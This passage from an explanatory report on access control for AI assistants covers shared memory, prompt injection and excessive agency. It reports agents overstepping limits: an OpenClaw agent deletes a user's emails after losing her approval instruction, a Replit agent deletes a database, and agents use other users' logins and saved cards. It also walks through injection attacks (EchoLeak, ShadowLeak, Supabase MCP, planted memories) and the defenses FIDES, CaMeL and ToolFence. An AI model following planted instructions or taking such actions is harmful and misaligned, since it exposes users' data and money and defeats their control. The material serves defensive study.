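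The team reported the fault, and MemClaw's operators corrected it the next day. In a new test, all 36 forbidden fetches failed, and all 36 permitted fetches from other fleets worked. The service now returns "not found" for a forbidden fetch, so it doesn't reveal that the memory exists. The evidence for the original fault is weaker, because it comes from a small test and an inspection of the code, and nobody can repeat the test on the corrected service.

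Search also returned secrets outside the requesting agent's scope in 72 of the 164 searches for one. These searches used a key with rights to the whole tenant and relied on a fleet filter in the request, so the result shows that the filter was unreliable. It does not show that agents with narrower keys could retrieve these secrets.

Liu's system puts the check inside the function that looks up an item, so a programmer adding a new feature can't forget it. An operator should list every function that returns a memory, including exports and debugging tools, and confirm that each applies the same rule.

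### Access rules that change during a conversation

Real access rules can be more detailed than a list of participants. A patient's sister may be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the test results, and the patient may later ask the assistant to forget something. *GATEMEM* (2026) tests such cases in 91 long invented histories from medical, office, education and household settings, in which people question the assistant at a total of 2,218 points.

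The benchmark measures utility *U*, the share of legitimate questions the assistant answers correctly. It also measures the access violation rate *A* and the forgetting failure rate *F*, and combines all three:

Score = *U*(1 − *A*)(1 − *F*)

An assistant that refuses everything therefore scores zero, and so does one that always leaks. The table shows GPT-5.4's office results as percentages.

| How the assistant remembers | Utility | Access violations | Forgetting failures | Combined score |
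|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 56.5 |
| Search of earlier messages | 74.0 | 29.8 | 9.5 | 47.0 |
| Search with requester and policy data | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 | 57.0 |
| A-MEM, a memory system | 79.2 | 31.0 | 11.7 | 48.3 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 40.3 | 16.4 | 14.4 | 28.8 |

The full history gives the model all the information it needs, but also information it should withhold. In this setting, adding policy data to the search reduced violations by a third without lowering utility. In the medical setting, it reduced violations from 25.0 to 10.9 per cent, but utility fell from 64.8 to 37.1 per cent. The highest score in the study was 80.1, for GPT-5.4 with the full history in the medical setting. Several newer generations of models have since appeared and may do better.

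An answer can leak information even when the assistant appears to hold back. In one case, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was for dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection. A system based on GPT-4o-mini marked its answer as redacted but confirmed that the chart was for a sexually transmitted infection. The access violation rate also counts answers that should have been a refusal or a redaction but weren't, so not every violation revealed a secret.

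*GATEMEM* tests forgetting only by what the assistant says afterwards, so a system can pass while the deleted text remains in its files or backups. The benchmark also can't test the audience rule, because none of its 2,218 checkpoints includes the audience labels the rule needs.

### Passwords in shared memory

Some agents save login details so that they can repeat a task later. If the memory is shared, the agent might use one person's password while working for another, which would make it a confused deputy even without an attacker. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studies this problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users.

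One experiment put 763 past logins into a single memory. The search returned another user's login for 84.7 per cent of the apps that tasks required, but the models rarely used it. DeepSeek's model used another user's login in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

So and colleagues then created a deliberately risky case by replacing the user's own login for one app with someone else's and presenting it as the user's record. Seven models used the wrong login in 80 to 94 per cent of runs, and changed the other person's account in up to 43 per cent. When the user's own login was also present, the number of runs in which DeepSeek used the wrong one fell from 31 of 35 to one, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it fell from 31 to none.

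Across both sets of tasks, naming the owner at the start of each note reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. A label at the end of the line was much less effective, leaving misuse in 28 of 35 runs for Claude Sonnet 5. An added instruction to use only the requester's logins left misuse in 25. However, when the memory held only the user's own logins, naming the owner led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks.

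The name protects the account only if it is correct. When So and colleagues wrote the current user's name beside someone else's login, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 used the login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs, respectively. When the name was in a separate field at the start of the line, they used the login in 32 and 30 runs. The application should therefore take the owner's name from the authenticated session, as it does for any other memory.

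An operator might not notice the misuse from task results. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's success check while using another person's account. In one, it bought the requested earbuds with someone else's saved card.

So and colleagues treat owner names as a second layer of protection after access control. Of the measures they considered, only a separate store for each user kept other people's logins out of the context entirely. An assistant that uses access tokens doesn't need to save passwords.

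## How far do entitlement checks limit prompt injection?

An entitlement check can admit text that Mara has a right to read but that may be unsafe for her assistant to act on. For example, a stranger can email her instructions for the assistant. The email passes the check and enters the context because she is allowed to read her own mail. The check doesn't establish whether the sender is allowed to direct her assistant.

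Most authors have authority over some matters and none over others:

| Text in the context | May Mara read it? | What may its author decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's own request | Yes | What the assistant does, within her rights |
| The leave policy | Yes | How the company calculates leave pay |
| An email from her childcare provider | Yes | The provider's own fees and opening hours |
| An email from a stranger | Yes | Nothing |

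In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) use this kind of authority to define indirect prompt injection, in which the attack arrives through material the agent reads. Under their definition, a text is an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In one of their examples, an agent settling a dispute over a damaged item has to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer submits evidence claiming that $1,074.99 is due. Even if the evidence contains no command, it is an injection, because the buyer has no authority over the amount. If the agent only had to report why the buyer wanted a refund, a false story about damage would be ordinary misinformation.

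A filter that looks for commands would therefore miss some attacks and block some legitimate messages, such as a note from Mara's manager asking her to send the rota to the team.

### What read and write permissions achieve

Entitlement checks still limit what a misled model can reach. If Mara asks about leave and the orchestrator lets the assistant open only the leave policy and her payslip, no email can make it open her colleague Omar's payslip. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, no injected wording got past the permission check. But the check can't protect Mara's own payslip, which a thief may want, because the assistant needs to open it.

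Write permissions limit who can plant text. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker who wants to poison a document search needs only a way to add text to the collection, not access to the model. The text must then match a question closely enough for the search to return it, and it must mislead the model. If only five HR employees can edit the policy folder, an attacker needs the help or the account of one of them to add text there.

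Mara's inbox has no such protection, but the orchestrator can limit the exposure by loading only the sources each task needs. For a question about leave rules, it can search the policy folder without loading her email. When she asks about her email, the assistant still has to read what strangers wrote.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security research group Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked through the flaw.

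*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on Copilot. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search loaded the email along with internal material. The model followed the instructions, and its answer made the employee's browser send internal data to an outside address without the employee clicking anything. The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and files it had fetched.

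The attack got past Copilot's classifier for injected instructions, its filter for outside links and its restriction on where the page could load content from. But the read permissions worked as designed, because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the files. Ravia locates the failure in letting text from outside the company direct the use of data from inside it. Copilot became a confused deputy, using the employee's rights on behalf of the email's sender.

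Narrower file permissions would have reduced what the attacker could take, but the employee needed her files. Copilot could address the failure itself by keeping outside email out of any context that holds internal files. It could also treat every address an answer can contact as a reader, and block the answer if that reader has no right to the data. Customers couldn't impose either restriction, since Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

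The service that sends the data has to check the destination. In ShadowLeak, a related 2025 demonstration, an email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send inbox data to an outside address. The request came from the service itself, so it might never appear in the user's browser or the company's monitoring, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

### The Supabase demonstration

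*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarizes an attack that the security company General Analysis demonstrated in mid-2025 on an agent with far broader access than its task required. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets from a database hosted by Supabase. The assistant connects through an MCP server using a role called `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level security. Customers write the tickets, so any of them can put text into the assistant's context.

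Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) explains how an attacker's instructions in a ticket could lead an assistant to read private data and copy it into a field the attacker could see. The database had rules about who could read which rows, but they didn't apply to the assistant's role.

Listing tickets requires read access to one table. With only that access, a misled assistant could not have read the private tables or written anything back. A read-only role covering the whole database could still have let the private data into the context, and the assistant might have sent it out through another tool.

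| | EchoLeak | Supabase demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Who could plant text | Anyone with the employee's email address | Any customer who could write a ticket |
| Whose rights the assistant used | The employee's own | Those of a role exempt from row-level rules |
| How the data got out | A request to an outside address | A field the customer could read |
| Narrower entitlement that would have changed the outcome | No sending to readers without a right to the data | Read-only access to the ticket table |

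Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, text that may contain malicious instructions and a way to send data out. A narrow database role puts most of the private data out of the model's reach. Removing any of the three from Copilot is harder, because people use it to work with their own email and files.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

An assistant that must handle both private data and outside text needs to track them when they mix. Information-flow control does this by labeling data and carrying the labels through every step to the final action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a secrecy label that lists who may read the data and a trust label that records whether an attacker could have written it.

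When the assistant combines texts *x* and *y*, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

trusted(*x* + *y*) = trusted(*x*) and trusted(*y*)

A tool call also gets a label from the context in which the model proposed it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, allow a tool to send data out if at least one of two conditions holds:

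- The decision to send came from a trusted context.
- Every recipient may read the data.

Suppose Mara's assistant is about to email the town's childcare office. Its context may contain a public web page that anyone can edit, Mara's payslip, both or neither. Only Mara and the payroll staff are allowed to read the payslip.

| | No payslip in the context | Payslip in the context |
|---|---|---|
| **No web page** | Trusted and public: send | Trusted and secret: send |
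| **Web page loaded** | Untrusted and public: send | Untrusted and secret: block |

With both in the context, the check works like this:

1. The web page arrives with the labels "everyone may read" and "untrusted".
2. The payslip arrives with the labels "Mara and payroll may read" and "trusted".
3. The context now has the labels "Mara and payroll may read" and "untrusted".
4. The model proposes an email to the childcare office, and the email inherits these labels.
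5. The childcare office isn't among the readers, and the decision came from an untrusted context, so ordinary code blocks the email.

If only the payslip is present, no outsider can have influenced the decision, so the code assumes that Mara wanted the email and allows it. If only the page is present, the email contains nothing secret, but the page's author might still influence the email's wording or recipient. This is why Costa and colleagues write that a secrecy rule alone limits the effect of injection but doesn't prevent it. For payments and other actions with serious consequences, their policy always requires a trusted context.

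The blocked email may have been harmless. Perhaps the page only gave the office's opening hours, and Mara did want to send her payslip. The labels can't distinguish this from an attack, so the assistant has to ask her.

### FIDES

Under these rules, a single outside email makes the whole context untrusted and can block much of the assistant's later work. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to avoid this. It puts untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents.

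Some tasks depend on the content of the text. For these, FIDES uses a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but can't call tools. If Mara wants the assistant to check her latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar, it could proceed as follows:

1. FIDES stores the emails in a variable.
2. The quarantined model reads them and determines whether they include a meeting request. It can output only "yes" or "no".
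3. The main model sees "yes" and decides to create a calendar entry.
4. The quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The calendar tool receives that variable.

An attacker can still cause a false "yes" and put a bogus meeting in the calendar. But one word can't carry instructions to the main model, so the email can't start a payment.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. Excluding cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly, 152 attacks succeeded without protection. With FIDES but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, and with the checks on, none did. The same checks also stopped every attack on an ordinary agent, but FIDES completes more tasks under them than the ordinary agent does. The table shows the percentage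 of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, policy checks | FIDES, policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES therefore stopped every attack but completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model that used the variables better, its lead over an ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. Many of the remaining failures were intentional. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent if an outsider could have written the file.

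The zero result also depends on how the data was labeled. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know in advance where attacks will come from. They also assumed that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so FIDES doesn't protect against a poisoned description.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further and fixes the plan before the assistant reads anything from outside. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a planning model that writes a Python program of tool calls, and a quarantined model that processes untrusted data but can't influence the order of the steps. If Mara asks the assistant to email her leave dates to her childcare provider, the program might look up the dates, find the provider's address and send the message, and text found along the way can't add a payment to it.

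Text can still change the values that the program uses. If the program takes the provider's address from a recent email, an attacker's email could supply a different address, and the planned message would go to the wrong person. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) distinguishes control over the sequence of actions from control over the data in them. Splitting the models protects the sequence, and CaMeL protects the data by tracking where each value came from and checking a policy before each tool call.

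Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two recent models. They found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that a program for the user's task would never include, so fixing the plan in advance is usually enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attacker could also use the planned steps. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 37.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the checks off.

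Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. If a program skips a step because of a secret value, the skip can reveal something about that value, but CaMeL doesn't mark the result as secret. Their system closes such gaps, and they proved its security properties in Lean, a proof-checking language. The system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs.

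Both failures came from the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues let a program declare untrusted data trustworthy, because the agent couldn't pay a genuine bill otherwise. Without that option, the system blocked the attack. When a user tells an agent to follow a file, anyone who can edit the file can direct the agent. The company's best protection is then to restrict who can edit the file, using ordinary write permissions.

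### Attacks that stay within the task

Other tests in 2026 also found that CaMeL stops most attacks but completes far fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Zhang and colleagues wrote 90 cases in which the attack changes a detail of the user's task, such as an amount or a recipient, instead of giving the agent a new task. Across five models, these attacks succeeded in 17.0 per cent of runs without a defense and 1.3 per cent with CaMeL. But when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 13.3 per cent of the tasks, compared with 95.3 per cent for an undefended agent, so some of its resistance may come from failing to carry out tasks at all.

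*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another set of attacks. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5 to 2.5 per cent and completed 27.5 per cent of tasks. PromptArmor, which detects and removes injected text, let 7.5 per cent of attacks succeed but completed 90 per cent of tasks. A company might prefer PromptArmor for an assistant that can only draft text, but not for one that can make payments.

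A detector's success also depends on the kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that removes suspicious text before the agent sees it. With the detector in place, attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue succeeded in 2.4 per cent of runs. Attacks that misstated facts, such as whether a refund had been authorized, succeeded in 12.1 per cent, because they look like ordinary business information.

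Restricting the agent's tools hardly helped. Progent, a defense that checks each call against a policy written for the task, left attack success at 15.4 per cent. The agent needed the refund tool to do its job, so an attack could inflate a refund through a permitted tool. When the researchers traced the runs of two models, they found that the checks had stopped only a few attacked calls, all because of their arguments and none because of the choice of tool.

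Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. Entitlement checks would then cover which source may decide a value, as well as who may read or write data. The refund amount would have to come from the order record, and the account for Mara's salary from payroll, even if an email gave different details. A company can write such rules for a few high-risk values. Writing them for the wording of an email would be much harder, because every sentence might draw on a different source.

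The rules are also hard to write for an agent with one very general tool. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, includes a coding agent that writes free-form shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. *INFUSE* reports that a check based on CaMeL's principles barely changed the success of attacks on this agent. The check left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, so the result doesn't show how the full system would perform.

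### Counting the approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons overstate the drawbacks of label checks. The unprotected agent in such tests never has to ask permission, whereas many real agents ask the user to approve every consequential action. They therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without any approval. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini model.

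| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the model the labels and policies, so it can plan actions that need fewer approvals. It can also ask the user to endorse a text as trustworthy. If a colleague emails Mara a list of ten tasks for the assistant, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

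Fewer requests may help Mara read each one properly, since people who see too many tend to approve them without thinking. But when she endorses an email, she endorses everything in it, including any instruction she overlooked. The study assumes that users approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones, so it doesn't measure such mistakes. An assistant could reduce the risk by showing her the ten jobs it found and asking her to endorse that list instead of the whole email.

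### Instructions planted in memory

A planted instruction can also take effect much later if the assistant saves it. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in software development. An outsider puts an instruction in a comment on a proposed code change, and a reviewing agent includes it in its summary. The system stores the summary, and another agent later retrieves it as trusted information and releases malicious code.

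The audience rule admits a memory only if everyone present belongs to its original audience, which limits how far a planted memory can spread. In Liu's system, code fixes the audience when it saves the memory, so the planted text can't widen it. If Bob plants an instruction in a group chat with Mara and Alice, it can't enter a conversation that includes Omar. It can still reach Bob, Alice and Mara, because the rule protects only confidentiality.

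Mara is the most exposed of the three, because her assistant can recall any memory when she is alone with it. Bob's instruction may therefore enter the context alongside her private notes, which is the same combination of untrusted and secret text as in the childcare example. The audience rule permits this because Mara is allowed to see both texts.

A trust label stored with each memory would let the orchestrator recognize the combination. Costa and colleagues describe a label that lists everyone who could have written a text. When software combines texts, the new label includes all their possible writers but only the permitted readers they share. A summary of the group chat would list Mara, Alice and Bob as possible writers, and a later summary based on it would keep all three names. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, labels that recorded a memory's source stopped models from acting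 on claims that the user had never approved.

If the assistant recalls Bob's memory in Mara's private chat, the context becomes untrusted, and the assistant has to ask Mara before it sends any of her private notes to someone else. Most of a busy assistant's memories involve other people, so it could have to ask her often. Storing those memories in variables, as FIDES does with email, would let the assistant use many of them without making the whole conversation untrusted.

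## How far do entitlement checks limit excessive agency?

An assistant might do something its user never wanted after following an injected instruction, misreading a vague request or making up a fact. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong.

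Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection stayed first, although it wouldn't have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies fighting it so hard that few successful attacks reach public databases. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a supporter of the project, said in an OWASP announcement (2026) that excessive agency is the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly.

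### Functions, permissions and autonomy

Both editions name the same three causes. The examples and controls below come from the 2025 text.

| Cause | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | A tool for reading documents can also change and delete them | Offer only the functions the task needs |
| Excessive permissions | A tool for reading one user's documents logs in with an account that can open everyone's | Use the user's own rights, with the narrowest scope that works |
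| Excessive autonomy | A tool deletes documents without asking anyone | Have a person approve high-impact actions |

OWASP illustrates all three with an assistant that summarizes a user's email through a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email could lead the assistant to forward private messages to the attacker. The developer could prevent this with a plugin that can only read, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message.

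The first two remedies are entitlement checks, which an administrator can set before anyone uses the assistant and ordinary code then enforces on every request. Autonomy is harder to limit this way. If Mara's assistant is allowed to send email for her, a role-based check will permit the five-hundredth message as well as the first. It has no rule for whether Mara should see a particular message before it goes out.

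OWASP also has a list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. It has separate entries for the misuse of permitted tools and the abuse of identities and privileges. Tool misuse can result from ambiguous prompts, excess privileges or poisoned inputs, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

### Damage without an attacker

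An OpenClaw agent deleted Summer Yue's emails after losing her instruction to wait for approval. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it used access that she had given it. A check of her rights would have allowed every deletion, because she is entitled to delete her own email.

All three of OWASP's causes of excessive agency were present. The agent's task was to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but it could also delete them, its login allowed this, and nothing outside the model required her approval. With a read-only login, the agent could still have made its suggestions. After approving a list, she could have given it permission to delete only those emails.

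OWASP also recommends rate limits, which give people time to notice harmful actions but don't prevent them. With a limit of ten deletions an hour, Yue would probably have lost a few emails instead of hundreds. Her messages telling the agent to stop only added text to the model's input, whereas withdrawing the agent's login would have blocked further deletions at the email service, whatever the model did.

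Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the "Replit meltdown" of July 2025, when a coding agent deleted a database, as an example of a rogue agent. That label describes the agent's behavior, but the damage also depended on the agent having permission to delete the database.

### Whom to pay

Some tasks can't be done without the dangerous function. Suppose Mara asks her assistant to pay $100 to the childcare provider named in her December bill. It needs a payment tool:

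```
send_money(recipient, amount)
```

The discovery and invocation checks confirm that Mara and her assistant may use this tool. But another email in her inbox gives different account details, and the model puts those in the call. The user, tool and amount are still correct, so both checks pass and the money goes to the wrong person.

The rule for Mara's payslip avoided this problem by comparing the employee number in the call with the one in her token. Her token can't contain the right recipient for a payment, because that depends on what she asked for today. A fixed list of approved payees would stop payments to strangers, but the assistant could still pay the wrong payee on the list, and it couldn't pay a new childcare provider until someone added the provider.

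Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, use the term within-tool hijacking for attacks that need only the tools the user's task already requires, called with different arguments. They compared the tool calls that each attack in the AgentDojo benchmark requires with those the user's task requires. Of 609 combinations of attack and task, 524 needed at least one extra tool and 85 needed only different arguments. Limiting the assistant to exactly the tools each task required would therefore still leave the attack possible in 14 per cent of combinations.

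### How ToolFence checks a payment

ToolFence limits the arguments of a call as well as the choice of tool. It would handle Mara's payment like this:

1. A planning model receives her request and a reviewed list of tools and their arguments. It sees no email, web page or outside tool description.
2. The planner lists the calls that the request justifies. For any action with side effects, it has to identify the supporting words in her request, and code confirms that those words are there.
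3. The planner gives each argument one of three types. A fixed argument must have the exact value in the request or a trusted record. A derived argument must come from a named source, such as a field in the bill. The model may choose a free argument.
4. Code replaces the planner's labels for what each tool does with labels from the reviewed list, so the planner can't pass off a payment as a harmless lookup.
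5. The assistant starts work and reads the bill. Before each call, code compares the call with the plan and reserves one of the permitted uses.
6. If the payment succeeds, that use is spent. If it definitely didn't happen, the use becomes available again.

For Mara's request, the plan fixes the amount at $100, takes the recipient from the bill and allows one payment.

| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
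|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 to the provider named in the bill | Allowed | Both arguments match |
| Pay $100 to an account from another email | Blocked | The recipient didn't come from the bill |
| Pay the provider $1,000 | Blocked | The amount differs from the request |
| Pay before the assistant has read the bill | Blocked | The source of the recipient is missing |
| Pay the provider $100 again | Blocked | No uses remain |

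A plan made this early can omit a necessary step. If Mara asks the assistant to reply to an email with a file from her online storage, the plan may not include searching for the file. ToolFence then refers the missing permission to a separate model, which decides whether her request justifies it. If that model approves, the assistant has to propose the search call again, and code checks it against the new permission.

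Models therefore still help decide what the assistant may do. The planner can't open any records, so its job is simpler than that of the agents in DeputyBench, which often opened protected records before checking whether they were allowed to. But the reviewer may be working during an attack, and the request it receives may result from that attack.

### What ToolFence stops

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models on four existing benchmarks. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-max as percentages.

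| Benchmark and type of attack | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, no defense | Ordinary tasks completed, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: injected tool results | 21.2 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| ASB: injected tool results and memories | 40.2 | 4.2 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| MCPTox: malicious tool descriptions | 38.1 | 6.1 | 67.2 | 65.4 |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3 | 29.4 | 62.4 | 61.1 |

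CaMeL also stopped every AgentDojo attack but completed only 43.1 per cent of ordinary tasks. It averaged 81.7 seconds per task in a sample of 200, compared with 10.3 for ToolFence and 6.3 without a defense.

In a test with Llama 3.3, the researchers removed parts of ToolFence one at a time. Removing the limits on arguments weakened the protection most, raising the attack success rate from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent. The rate for an agent with no defense was 45.4 per cent. Removing the reviewer hardly changed the attack success rate, but it reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 per cent, below the undefended agent's 40.1 per cent.

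A further test used 285 forbidden calls and 227 legitimate ones, and added one condition at a time:

| Conditions a call had to meet | Forbidden calls blocked, of 285 |
|---|---|
| Permitted tool | 31 |
| Also the right source for each argument | 54 |
| Also the right stage of the task | 167 |
| Also a permitted use remaining | 280 |

No condition blocked a legitimate call. Checking only the tool allowed 254 of the forbidden calls (89 per cent). The researchers added the wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test themselves, so the numbers don't measure how common each kind of misuse is in practice.

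The five calls that passed every condition came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. ToolFence can't detect this, because the account came from the user. If a fraudster persuades Mara that her childcare provider has changed banks and she types in the new account number, the payment will pass. It will also pass if someone alters the bill before the assistant reads it.

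Attacks spread over many steps succeeded most often against ToolFence, at rates between 20.1 and 38.3 per cent for the three models tested. An attacker can plant text in several records so that a harmful action looks like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewer may then approve too broad a permission. All the attacks came from existing benchmarks rather than from people trying to get around ToolFence, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

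### A permission for each request

If Mara asks for a list of her leave requests, the assistant doesn't need the right to delete them, even though it may need that right tomorrow. So the set *N*, what the current request needs, changes from one request to the next.

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) approximate *N* with a short-lived record they call an intent certificate. A gateway derives it from the user's own message, never from an attachment or a tool result. The certificate lists the permitted kinds of action (such as reading or deleting), the records they may affect, and when the permission ends.

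The gateway first uses the certificate to hide tools that the request doesn't justify. When the model proposes a call, the gateway checks the arguments and the expected effect against the certificate. If Mara asks the assistant to record an expense of $23.50, a call for $2,350 fails. If she asks it to delete leave request 123, a call to delete request 124 also fails.

Suppose she instead asks the assistant to find duplicate requests, show them to her and delete the one she chooses. A single certificate for the whole job would allow deletion before she had chosen anything. The gateway therefore issues one certificate for finding and showing the duplicates and, after she picks one, another for deleting it, an arrangement that would also have suited Yue's inbox.

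A certificate can only remove rights that the ordinary access policy grants:

tools visible with the certificate ⊆ tools visible under the ordinary policy

This holds even if an attacker influences the certificate. But the certificate limits the assistant to what Mara asked for only if the software interpreted her request correctly and the tools do what their descriptions say. If she writes "clear my leave requests", wanting her manager to approve them, a certificate to delete them would still be within her ordinary rights.

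A small test with 12 tasks and seven tools shows why the gateway needs both to hide tools and to check the arguments of each call. Hiding tools alone let two of seven unsafe tasks through, because a permitted tool can still receive the wrong arguments. Checking calls alone stopped all seven, but the model could still see dangerous tools it had no reason to use. With both steps, no unsafe action went through and the model saw none of those tools.

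In 306 trials with real models, the gateway completed no unsafe action, but in 9 to 27 per cent of the cases that called for a refusal, it accepted an unsafe action as a draft for a person to review. Zhu and Wang count these drafts as failures because a careless reviewer could approve one. They could eliminate the drafts by tightening the certificates, but the assistant then completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

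### Data that may be read but not sent

A tool call can serve the user's request and still disclose too much. Mara's assistant is allowed to read her due date to plan her parental leave. If she asks it to order a desk chair, the supplier doesn't need that date. But a document from the supplier might state that customers must provide their personal details, and the assistant could then enter the date in the order form's notes field.

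In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such claims. They asked five DeepSeek and Claude models to prepare a product offer from an invented customer profile. Company policy prohibited sending the customer's age, gender, income bracket or occupation. Most sessions included a memo claiming that these fields were required, worded more forcefully in some sessions than in others.

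The models copied at least one prohibited value into the tool call in 60 of 120 sessions, and on average they copied more than three of the four. In the 90 sessions where the model was told about the policy, 40 calls still contained prohibited data. Even the strictest wording, which told the model to put the policy above any memo, left 8 leaks in 30 sessions. The three Claude models accounted for all eight, and the two DeepSeek models had none.

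The model's reply to the user often gave no sign of the leak, so a company has to inspect the call itself. The researchers captured the calls without sending them and used one kind of task, so the rates don't show how often deployed assistants leak data.

Their proposed monitor checks each call after the model writes it and before it runs. It allows a piece of data only if

allow(source, data, purpose, destination, field) = yes

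The company sets the purpose and destination in advance, and the model can't change them. For Mara's due date, the rule could allow its use for leave planning in the HR system and prohibit its use in a furniture order. The monitor can block the call, remove the data, replace it with something less specific or request approval.

In a small test with replayed calls, the monitor blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones. Dong and colleagues haven't tested it with running agents. The monitor detects exact copies and conversions that the company has registered, such as turning an income into a customer category. It may miss a paraphrase, such as "she will be away from early May" in place of the due date.

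The three systems cover different mistakes:

| | ToolFence | Intent certificates | Dong and colleagues' monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the code compares | Each argument with its permitted source | The call's effect with the user's request | Each piece of data with its permitted purpose, destination and field |
| What the company has to provide | A reviewed list of tools and sensitive arguments | Reliable limits on what each tool can do | Labels on all protected data |
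| What can get through | A wrong account that the user supplied | An action based on a misread request | A paraphrase of protected data |

A company may need more than one of these defenses. ToolFence could ensure that Mara's payment reaches the right childcare provider, but if its plan treats the payment reference as a free argument, the model could put her salary in the reference. Dong and colleagues' monitor could detect the salary, but it wouldn't flag a payment to the wrong account that contained no protected data.

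### Asking a person

When code can't determine whether an action is right, a person can review it. OWASP recommends human approval for high-impact actions, with the approval step built into the tool or the system behind it. If the step exists only as an instruction to the model, the model can lose that instruction, as Yue's agent did.

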